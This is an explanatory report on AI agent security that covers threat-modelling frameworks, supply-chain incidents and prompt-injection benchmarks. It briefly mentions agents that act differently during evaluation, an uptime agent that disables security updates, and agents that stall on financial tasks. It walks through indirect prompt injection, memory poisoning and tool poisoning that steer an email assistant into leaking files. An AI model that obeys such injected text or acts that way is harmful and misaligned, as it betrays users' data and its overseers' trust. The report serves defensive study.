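# Finding, classifying and fixing vulnerabilities in AI agents: the existing security frameworks and their gaps

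## What a vulnerability in an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, browse the web, answer customers and handle email. Because an agent acts, a flaw in it can do more damage than a wrong answer on a screen. Someone who exploits the flaw may read private files, send messages in another person's name or run programs on a company's computers. Security specialists have decades-old routines for finding, naming, scoring and repairing flaws in ordinary software. The people who build and run agents have mostly borrowed these routines, but how well they fit depends on how an agent works.

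### The parts of an agent and the loop they run in

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding, also called the harness, is ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, stores its memory and enforces permissions. The model only takes in and produces text, so when its output contains a request to send an email, the harness sends the email.

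*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into two kinds. Retrieval tools fetch information, such as search results or the contents of a file, and execution tools change something, for instance by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. A tool may come from the agent's developer or from a third party, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An agent's memory holds knowledge and a history of past actions, which the agent usually searches by similarity of meaning. An agent also needs credentials, the secret keys or tokens that authorize it to use services such as a mail server or database. Some systems contain several agents, or agents that create sub-agents for part of a job, and one agent's output becomes another's input.

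An agent runs in a loop. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the user's request, any relevant notes from memory and the descriptions of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces a plan or a next action. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt for the model to read again. To update a file, for example, the agent calls a tool that reads the file, writes new content and calls a second tool that saves it. In conventional software a programmer fixes that sequence in advance, but in most agents the model chooses it during the run. Security problems arise because the model bases this choice partly on what it has just read. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how they spread: a malicious input alters a decision, the decision changes memory or triggers a tool, the tool changes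 something outside the agent, and the agent takes in the changed state on its next turn.

### An office email assistant

Suppose a company gives each office employee an assistant that reads their incoming email, searches company files, sends mail without asking for approval and keeps notes between sessions. The search tool can open only the files that the employee may open, and the mail tools work only on the employee's own mailbox. Each tool uses credentials that the employee has delegated to it. The assistant works with no other agents and cannot modify itself.

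This is a fairly careful design. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of over-broad permission, and the company has avoided that mistake. The assistant is still very open in other ways. Kim and colleagues grade agents on several dimensions of flexibility, and more flexibility on any of them tends to reduce security. The assistant would rank near the top for input (anyone can send it an email), workflow, actions and memory. It would rank in the middle only for tools, because its set of tools is fixed and known.

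An outsider sends the employee a message with an instruction hidden in it. The employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. The harness puts the message into the prompt, and the model treats the hidden instruction as part of its task. It uses the search tool to get a confidential file, then uses the mail tool to send the file to an outside address. The harness permits every call. Nobody has stolen a password, and each tool has worked as its programmer intended.

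This attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or web page. (In a direct prompt injection, the attacker can write into the agent's own input.) Kim and colleagues class indirect injection among the attacks open to an adversary who has no access to the agent and can only plant text where the agent will look. They regard this adversary as the most constrained, but also as highly realistic. The incidents they collect include a prompt injection that reached private GitHub repositories and data thefts through document attachments and email forwarding.

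### Vulnerability, weakness, threat, incident

*Vulnerability*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that helps researchers and vendors handle newly found flaws, defines a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Besides coding mistakes, the causes it lists include configuration, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment. This breadth is useful here because the assistant's code may contain no errors. Its vulnerability is the combination of taking in text from strangers, having access to confidential files and sending mail without a check. The policy being violated is probably implicit, since few companies have written down that strangers may not direct the file search.

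A weakness is a general type of flaw, and a vulnerability is an instance of it in a particular system. *About CWE*, published by MITRE, the US non-profit that hosts the main catalogue of weaknesses, defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. Treating outside text as an instruction is a weakness, and this company's assistant has a vulnerability because of it.

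A threat is a way harm could happen, whether or not a given system is open to it. NIST counts as a threat any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation through its information systems. A rival who would send such an email is a threat even to a firm whose assistant cannot send email.

An incident has occurred once the file leaves the company. NIST's incident-response guidance also counts events that "imminently" jeopardise a system, so a leak that a mail filter caught at the last moment could also qualify. An incident does not need an attacker, because NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* covers flaws that somebody may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. If an assistant misreads a request and mails the file to the wrong client, the same lack of a check on sending has caused an incident.

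CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* follows the US Department of Defense in distinguishing remediation, which eliminates a vulnerability, from mitigation, which reduces its impact but leaves it in place. CERT/CC prefers a full fix in nearly all cases and treats mitigation as a stopgap. A full fix is hard to achieve in agents, so it is more practical to define remediation more loosely, to include reducing the risk to an accepted level and checking the result. If the company required employees to approve every message to an outside address, that would be a mitigation. The model would still follow the hidden instruction, but the file wouldn't be sent until an employee approved it, so the protection would depend on how carefully the employee checked.

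### The usual handling of a software flaw

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. A finder discovers the flaw, a vendor confirms it and prepares a patch, and whoever runs the software installs it. An organisation with a system to protect has work to do before the discovery and after the patch, and from its side the process has seven steps:

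1. Map the system: what its parts are, what each can reach, and where an attacker could get in.
2. Test it for vulnerabilities.
3. Classify each one by matching it to a known type.
4. Score its severity.
5. Record it under an identifier and tell the people it affects.
6. Repair it, and check that the repair works.
7. Monitor the running system for attacks and for new or returning flaws.

Three public systems support the middle steps. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of weakness. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard method for scoring severity from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023 (The Hacker News, *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System*, 2023). Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, so that different parties can be confident they mean the same flaw (CVE Program, *CVE Numbering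 Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, 2024).

An online shop might have a search box that pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. A tester types a fragment of SQL, the language the command is written in, and gets back other customers' records. This flaw is an SQL injection, listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration. The tester or the vendor scores its severity, and if other companies use the same shop software, the flaw receives a CVE identifier. A programmer then rewrites the query so that the database treats the visitor's text only as a value to look up, repeats the test and releases the patch. Shops that install the patch no longer have the flaw. This process works well because the fault is in one place in the code, the same input produces the same result each time, and the patched software doesn't change until someone releases another version.

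### Where agents strain the process

The most basic difficulty is that an agent's instructions and its data arrive in one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains why the fix for SQL injection has no equivalent here. A database can handle commands and values separately, so a programmer can ensure that a visitor's text is treated only as a value. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in how it works separates instructions from data. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it.

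David C thinks developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to the real instructions, or by marking outside text as data. He trusts filters for known phrases much less, because an attacker can reword endlessly. Based on current models, he judges that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has. If he is right, the sixth step means something different, because no patch can remove the flaw. Developers can then only make successful attacks rarer and less harmful, chiefly through conventional software limits on what the system can do.

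David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges manages to steer. The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's authority, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action was taken under a trusted identity. The email assistant has far less authority, but its logs would be just as unhelpful, because they would show searches of the employee's files and messages sent from the employee's mailbox, all under the employee's credentials. Least privilege, the rule that a system should have only the access its task requires, limits which files can leak but does not prevent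 the leak, because the assistant needs to read mail, find files and send mail to do its job.

The same attack can also succeed in one run and fail in another. Models usually pick each token partly by chance, and a small difference elsewhere in the prompt can change the outcome, so a malicious email may work once and fail the next time. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the goal a test defines. If an attack works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who sends a hundred copies will almost certainly succeed at least once. A vendor's failure to reproduce a reported attack is therefore weak evidence that the vulnerability is absent. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released code or other materials,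 and they list incomplete records of the agent's state during a run among the obstacles to reproducing results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, which would make a test that finds nothing even weaker evidence of security.

An agent's memory can keep an attack going after its original source is gone. Suppose the hidden instruction also causes the assistant to save a false note about where certain documents should go. The note remains after the employee deletes the email, and the next week the harness retrieves it and the model treats it as fact. A repair that only blocks new malicious emails would not remove the note. Kim and colleagues list memory poisoning under attackers who already have access to the agent's internals, but Baek and colleagues describe a route that needs no such access, in which content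 from an outside source persists in memory and later triggers an unauthorised action.

Finally, tools can change after the agent's release. A model chooses among tools by reading their names and descriptions, which are part of the same text stream as its other input. An attacker can put instructions there, a technique that Kim and colleagues call tool poisoning. According to the six agencies, a persuasively worded description gets a tool chosen more often even when no one intends harm. A third party that hosts a tool can change its description or behavior while the agent's version number stays the same. After such a change, earlier test results no longer describe the current system. The agencies similarly warn that if the harness checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

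### Defects in the harness and flaws in the model's behaviour

The six agencies advise organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks rather than create a separate discipline for agents. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among replies to the January request that agents bring new threats and that the established security principles still apply but need adapting.

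Much of what goes wrong in AI agents is familiar from other software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 GitHub security advisories for packages connected with large language models (LLMs). Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding a program object from untrusted data, which can run an attacker's code), with 22 each. The study found no weakness specific to LLMs. This probably doesn't contradict David C, though it appears to, because the two cover different problems. GitHub advisories concern published code that a maintainer can patch, but when an assistant obeys a stranger's email, there may be no faulty line of code to report. The study is therefore good evidence about harnesses and the software near them, but poor evidence about how often models misbehave.

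In its request for information, NIST set aside the flaws that agents share with other software, such as faults in login mechanisms, and asked about risks that come from the model. Some of these risks involve an attacker, who may feed the model malicious data or plant a backdoor in it. Others arise even when nobody has tampered with the model. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a reboot.

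Many flaws involve both the model and the code around it. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies vulnerabilities by whether the exploit passes through the model's operation. A malicious model file that runs an attacker's code when a program loads it does not count as "LLM-in-the-loop", because the model doesn't have to produce any output. A harness that runs dangerous commands from the model's output would count, even though a programmer can correct it. The study tested 20 combinations of AI agent and model on repairing 41 in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 75 others from the same software ecosystem. The in-the-loop ones were consistently harder and more expensive to fix. A benchmark of automatic repair presumably includes only flaws that can be fixed by changing code, so it leaves out the hardest cases.

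The email assistant could have both sorts of flaw. If its search tool returned files that the employee isn't allowed to open, that would be an ordinary defect in the harness. A programmer could find the missing check, add it and confirm the repair with one repeatable test. The leak through the hidden instruction has two causes: the model follows instructions it finds in an email, and the harness sends any email the model requests to any address. A company that rents its model from a supplier, as most do, can do little about the first cause, but it could fix the second in an afternoon.

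## Mapping an agent and the ways it can be attacked

To map an agent, a security team first lists its parts. The team then asks how an attacker could use each part, a step known as threat modelling.

### What goes into an inventory

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes security guidance. VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* lists five things an organisation should define for each agent: its owner, the identity it uses to reach other systems, its tool permissions, its level of autonomy and a way to stop it quickly. The inventory also needs the model, the memory, the material the agent reads and the software underneath. For the email assistant, it might look like this:

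| Item | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, exact version, date of the last change |
| Harness | Version, maintainer, and every software package it depends on, directly or indirectly |
| Tools | Search files, read mail, send mail, save notes; who publishes each tool, and the description the model sees |
| Data sources | Email from anyone; every file the employee may open |
| Credentials | The employee's delegated tokens: what each one permits, where it is stored, when it expires |
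| Memory | Notes kept between sessions; who can read and delete them |
| Autonomy | Sends mail without approval |
| Owner | A named person who approves changes |
| Shutdown | Who can stop the harness, and who can revoke the tokens |

The credentials entry should also record what the tokens are for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. The assistant's mail token is equally valid whether the employee asked for a message to be sent or a stranger's hidden instruction triggered it.

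Shutting down an agent takes two steps, stopping the harness and disabling its tokens, because the tokens keep working after the harness stops. In a scenario from OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), an attacker finds an agent's long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it without going through the agent. The attacker keeps that access until someone revokes or replaces the token.

### Dependencies and updates

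The software list is probably the hardest part to get right, because much of the software arrives indirectly. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many suppliers. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process. The malicious code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attacker's server. Datadog Security Labs notes that this was the real project, not a lookalike, so checking the publisher's name would not have helped.

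FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the attack. One of its engineers was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with an MCP plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and the plugin pulled in the malicious version. The malicious code ran every time Python started and then started Python again, so copies multiplied until the machine crashed. Without this bug in the malware, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

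LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) estimates that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but tells anyone who installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check. Installations that accepted whatever version was newest were exposed. The project's official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of the software and everything it needs) was safe because it pins its dependencies, specifying an exact version of each one.

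An inventory would not have prevented this attack. No customer's inventory would have included Trivy, which ran only on the developers' side. An inventory helps afterwards, when a company has to find out which of its agents loaded a bad version and which credentials were on the machines running them. LiteLLM advises affected users to treat all those credentials as stolen.

The second case involved postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email that someone published in September 2025 on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published an MCP server there. From version 1.0.16, an extra line in the package sent a blind copy of each email to an outside address. The code in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* shows that the tool reported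 back the message's ID, visible recipient and subject, but not the blind copy, so a model reading that report would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Koi, the security company that reported the backdoor, says developers had come to trust the tool over 15 clean versions, but by Snyk's timeline version 1.0.18 appeared on 17 September, only two days after version 1.0.0. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is also weak, since it assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Its point about removal is sounder, since installed copies kept working after the publisher deleted the package from npm. A company without a list of its MCP servers would have had trouble finding those copies.

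The list also has to identify the code correctly. In the copy of version 1.0.18 that Snyk printed, the package's description file gave the version as 1.0.14, and the server reported its version to agents as 1.0.0. A list built from either number would have recorded a harmless release. It is safer to record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, because it changes whenever the contents do. OWASP recommends signed components, continuous monitoring for changes, and a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of everything a program contains.

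### MAESTRO's seven layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, presents a threat-modelling method called MAESTRO. Huang starts from older methods such as Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang considers these categories still useful but finds that they neglect poisoned training data, unpredictable decisions by the agent and interactions between agents.

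An analyst using MAESTRO first divides the system into seven layers and goes through a list of threats for each. The analyst then looks for threats that cross layers, rates every threat by likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures, implements them, and monitors the result. The table shows some of the listed threats and applies each layer to the email assistant.

| Layer | Some of the listed threats | In the email assistant |
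|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Inputs crafted to mislead the model, backdoors, poisoned training data, model theft | The rented model, which may follow an instruction in an email |
| 2. Data operations | Tampering with data, data theft, compromised retrieval pipelines | Incoming mail, company files, saved notes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Malicious libraries, weak checks on input | The harness and packages such as LiteLLM |
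| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Malicious container images, movement from one machine to another | The server that holds the employees' tokens |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Leaks through logs, falsified monitoring data, evasion of detection | Logs that may contain confidential text and show only normal-looking actions |
| 6. Security and compliance | Attacks on AI used for security, breaches of regulation | An AI mail filter, if the company has one |
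| 7. Agent ecosystem | Goal manipulation, tool misuse, impersonation, dishonest marketplaces | Search and mail tools working for a stranger |

The sixth layer spans all the others. The threats that cross layers are supply-chain attacks, lateral movement (using access to one part to reach another), privilege escalation, data leakage and misaligned goals that spread between agents. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure in layer 4 and plants malicious data in the agent's data store in layer 2, which corrupts the model in layer 1 when its developers next update it.

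The leak from the email assistant crosses layers too. With the layer numbers in brackets, its path is:

**stranger's email → mailbox (2) → prompt (3) → model (1) → search tool (7) → confidential file (2) → prompt (3) → model (1) → mail tool (7) → outside address**

Outside the model, the company controls what enters the prompt, which files the search tool opens and where the mail tool sends messages. Blocking any one of these steps would break this path. The false note that the assistant may save follows a second path, from the model (1) to memory (2) and back into a later prompt (3). Blocking outgoing mail would not remove the note.

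MAESTRO helps most with the parts that an analyst focused on malicious emails would forget, such as the token server and the logs. It helps less with the email itself, because none of the seven lists names prompt injection. The term appears later, in a section on conversational agents, where the example is an attacker bypassing safety filters to obtain harmful output. The fourth step also calls for a risk matrix that the article does not supply, so analysts have to choose their own scale.

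Huang reports no test of whether different analysts using the method find the same threats. Even if they did, they would probably label them differently. The hidden instruction could reasonably count as a crafted input in layer 1, a compromised retrieval pipeline in layer 2, an input-validation attack in layer 3 or goal manipulation in layer 7. Different labels do little harm if everyone has found the same attack path. It would be worse if one analyst missed the saved note and another missed the logs. A company can guard against that by having two people model the agent separately and compare results.

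### OWASP's threats and Kim and colleagues' dimensions

OWASP acknowledges MAESTRO as a thorough extension of STRIDE and suggests that practitioners consider it. OWASP does not use it, partly because a formal methodology can put newcomers off and partly because MAESTRO includes threats to conventional software and machine learning, while OWASP wanted a list specific to agents. Version 1.1 of that list, from December 2025, contains 17 threats. OWASP (2025) called this version a minor update to match its Top 10 for agentic applications, a shorter ranking. To use the list, the analyst answers six questions, and each "yes" adds a group of threats to consider.

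| Question about the agent | Threats to consider | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work out its own steps? | T6 intent breaking and goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T8 repudiation and untraceability | Yes |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucination attacks | Yes |
| Does it act through tools? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected remote code execution and code attacks; T16 insecure inter-agent protocol abuse; T17 supply chain compromise | Yes |
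| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing and impersonation | Yes |
| Does it need human engagement to work? | T10 overwhelming the human in the loop; T15 human manipulation | Unclear |
| Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 agent communication poisoning; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems | No |

This is quicker than MAESTRO, and for the assistant it rules out three threats at once. The fifth question is harder to answer. The assistant sends mail without asking anyone, so an analyst might well answer "no" and skip T15. But in one of OWASP's T15 scenarios, a business assistant reads a hidden instruction and replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, so the user pays the attacker. The email assistant could easily do the same when it summarises an invoice.

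The threats also overlap. The leak fits T6, because the hidden instruction changes the agent's goal, and T2, because the agent misuses tools it is allowed to use. OWASP mentions agent hijacking under both. If the instruction made the assistant send messages in the employee's name, the attack would also match a scenario under T9. Two teams could therefore report different T-numbers for the same attack, and their counts of threats found would not be comparable. The document is also inconsistent about supply-chain risks. One passage, perhaps left over from an earlier version, says they need no new entry because OWASP's list for language-model applications covers them, but T17 is a new entry for those risks.

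Kim and colleagues start from design choices instead. Their seven dimensions are input trust, access sensitivity, workflow, action, memory, tools and user interface, and each has three levels of flexibility. For example, the levels of access sensitivity are no sensitive data, a predefined set of sensitive data, and arbitrary sensitive data. The assistant is at or near the highest of these levels, since it can search everything the employee is allowed to open.

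Three of the dimensions, input trust, memory and tools, determine how many places an attacker can get in. Workflow affects how easily the attacker can then redirect the model, because a model that chooses its own steps gives an attacker more to redirect. Access sensitivity, action and user interface determine how much damage follows. Kim and colleagues illustrate this sequence with EchoLeak, an attack on an enterprise assistant. A malicious document in an email entered through the agent's retrieval system, data flowed where it should not have, and private information reached the attacker's server without the user doing anything.

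This helps a designer choose what to restrict. An email assistant has to read email from outside, so reducing its access to files is more practical than reducing its exposure to strangers. However, the levels are too coarse to reflect every improvement. If the company let the assistant email only colleagues, it could no longer send mail to the outside address, but it would stay at the top level for action because it could still send mail.

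### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A full threat model takes time, but two shorter checks can show whether an agent has a dangerous combination of abilities. The checks have different conditions, though press summaries often treat them as the same.

The first comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things:

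- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data"

When all three conditions hold, an attacker can get the agent to fetch private data and send it out. The check covers only data theft. A tool that loads a web image or shows the user a link also meets the third condition, because it can carry information to an attacker. So removing the assistant's mail tool would not be enough if its chat window displayed images from any address the model produced.

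Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) took its inspiration partly from Willison's trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can "process untrustworthy inputs"
- **B:** it can have "access to sensitive systems or private data"
- **C:** it can "change state or communicate externally"

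An agent that needs all three within a single session, meaning one context window, should not run autonomously. It needs human approval or another reliable check.

Properties B and C are broader than the matching parts of the trifecta. Suppose a maintenance agent reads bug reports from the public and can delete records in a company's main database, but has no way to send information out. It does not meet Willison's third condition, but it has all three of Meta's properties, and a malicious bug report could cause it to destroy data.

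One gap in the Rule of Two is that it accepts an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things, if the agent has no access to sensitive systems or private data. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that this combination can still cause harm, and added that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta does warn that the rule is not enough against spam, excessive privileges and the agent's own mistakes, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

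The email assistant fails both checks because it combines all three abilities in one session. Meta describes an almost identical "Email-Bot" and gives three ways to make it comply: limit it to mail from trusted senders, remove its access to sensitive data, or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The third would probably suit an office best, since the assistant could still read all the mail and search the files.

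The assistant's memory makes the Rule of Two harder to apply. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. If it does, saving a note counts as property C, and restricting outgoing mail would not be enough to comply. If it does not, the company could split the work into two sessions, one that reads strangers' mail and files and another that sends messages but reads no outside mail, and each would appear to have only two properties. But a malicious email in the first session could plant a note that the harness loads into the second, so the company would also have to treat saved notes as untrustworthy input.

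Both checks also depend on the tools behaving as described. If the assistant's mail tool were postmark-mcp, the harness could check every recipient against an approved list and still miss the blind copy, because the tool added it after the harness had passed it the message.

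## Testing an agent for vulnerabilities

A map of an agent lists the ways it could be attacked, but a team has to test the agent to learn which attacks work. The team can scan the code and settings, run a published benchmark, use software to generate attacks, or ask people to break in. The cost rises roughly in that order, but each method finds different flaws, so the expensive ones don't replace the cheap ones.

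### Scanning code and configuration

A code scanner searches the harness for patterns that usually indicate a vulnerability, such as outside text that is passed to a system command. A configuration scanner checks settings for problems such as a token that never expires or a package without a pinned version. Neither needs to run the agent, so a team can repeat the scans after every change.

AI has made code scanning much more powerful. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. The model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. But Mozilla has also used successive Claude models to look for remaining bugs in the Firefox browser, and one of its engineers says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled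 the previous version's results.

In the email assistant, a scanner would probably catch a search tool that skips its permission check. It might also flag that the harness will send mail to any address. But it can't measure how often the model will follow a stranger's instructions, because nothing in the code determines that, so someone has to run the model to find out.

The cheapest way to test an agent for vulnerabilities is to run a probe scanner, which sends a model a stock list of hostile prompts and checks the replies automatically. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has a record of a run of one such scanner, Garak, on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model resisted 253 of 256 attempts at one kind of prompt injection. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports experiments in which a gpt-oss model had tools, some of which returned hostile instructions. These attacks succeeded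 in 28.5 per cent of cases. The two tests used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but a model that does well on a text probe can still be easy to hijack once it has tools.

### AgentDojo

*The Agent Knew* ran its experiment on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that researchers still use widely. AgentDojo has four simulated environments filled with invented data: an office workspace (email, calendar and files), a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Together they have 74 tools. The benchmark includes 97 tasks that a user might set and 27 goals that an attacker might have. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

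| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals (2024) | Cases (2024) | Cases (version 1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

In one Workspace case, the user wants to know how many appointments they have today, and the attacker wants the agent to email out a Facebook security code. The tester puts the attacker's instruction in something the agent has to read for the task, such as a calendar entry. The agent then runs as usual, choosing its own tool calls. One function checks the agent's answer and the changes in the environment to decide whether the user got what they asked for, and another checks whether the security code was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote both functions as ordinary code instead of using a language model as the judge,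 because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo has three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attack succeeds. Later papers don't always keep to these definitions. *SecOPD* (2026) counts any user task completed under attack towards utility, so an agent that answers the question and also leaks the code raises both utility under attack and the attack success rate.

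In 2024 the models solved fewer than 66 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't find this very surprising, since a weak model often fails to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that testers can partly separate incompetence from resistance in AgentDojo by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent fails even then, testers can infer little about its security from its failure under attack.

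An agent can also score well on security tests by doing very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers therefore switched to a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows that a filter can make an agent less useful. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a more recent model, in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Adding PIGuard, which screens for injected text, cut that to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks completed in normal use from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent.

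Comparing results over time is difficult because the benchmark has changed. *SecOPD* counts 949 cases in version 1.2.1, 320 more than in 2024. All the extra cases are in Workspace, with eight new attacker goals for each of the 40 tasks. In *The Agent Knew*, the gpt-oss model's attack success rate was 7 per cent in Workspace, 49 in Travel, 63 in Slack and 64 in Banking. These rates average 39 per cent when weighted by the 2024 mix of cases, but 28 per cent when weighted by the newer mix. This comparison assumes the model would do equally well on the original Workspace goals. Someone who compared an old overall score with a new one could mistake the effect of the extra Workspace cases for an improvement in security.

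Results also depend on how much the user leaves the agent to decide. *AutoDojo* tested newly generated attacks on Gemini-2.5-Flash in the banking environment. The attacks succeeded in 66.7 per cent of cases where the user had left the choice of action open, and in 13.9 per cent where the user had specified everything. Asking the email assistant to "deal with the morning's mail" is an example of an open request.

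Most AgentDojo tests put the hostile text in what a tool returns. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models with the same text placed either there or in the tool's description. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was more vulnerable to one placement was less vulnerable to the other. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time through tool output and 74.6 per cent through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9 and 6.8 per cent. These two models are extreme cases, and for the median model the rate through tool output was only 1.4 percentage points below the higher of the two rates. But a company can't know in advance whether its model is an exception. If the email assistant uses a third party's mail tool, the company should test the description as well as the emails.

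### Benchmarks for MCP, long tasks and groups of agents

Other benchmarks cover attacks that AgentDojo leaves out. Baek and colleagues list 11 benchmarks in all, including these four:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Security Bench | Attacks on planning, tool calls and the handling of replies when an agent uses MCP | 2,000 attacks, 405 tools |
| MCPTox | Malicious tool descriptions on real MCP servers | 1,348 cases, 45 servers |
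| AgentLAB | Attacks that develop over long interactions | 644 cases, 28 environments |
| TAMAS | Attacks on groups of agents | 300 hostile tasks, 100 harmless ones |

AgentLAB is the most useful of these for the email assistant because it tests memory in two phases. The attacker plants a false memory in the first, and the agent retrieves it in the second. A test that ends after one task would miss an attack in which the assistant saves a false note today and acts on it next week.

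*StepGuard* (2026) used another benchmark, AgentDyn, in which some of the instructions in outside material are helpful. An agent that refuses every such instruction could do well on a simpler test but would fail this one. The difficulty is realistic because office email often contains legitimate instructions, such as a client's request to send the invoice to a new department.

How vulnerable a group of agents appears depends on what researchers measure. Baek and colleagues compare two studies of how agents pass messages to one another. In one, agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable when an attacker altered the messages between them. The other measured how much private data an agent could extract from its neighbours, and chains were among the arrangements that leaked less. Neither result supports a general rule about which arrangement is safest.

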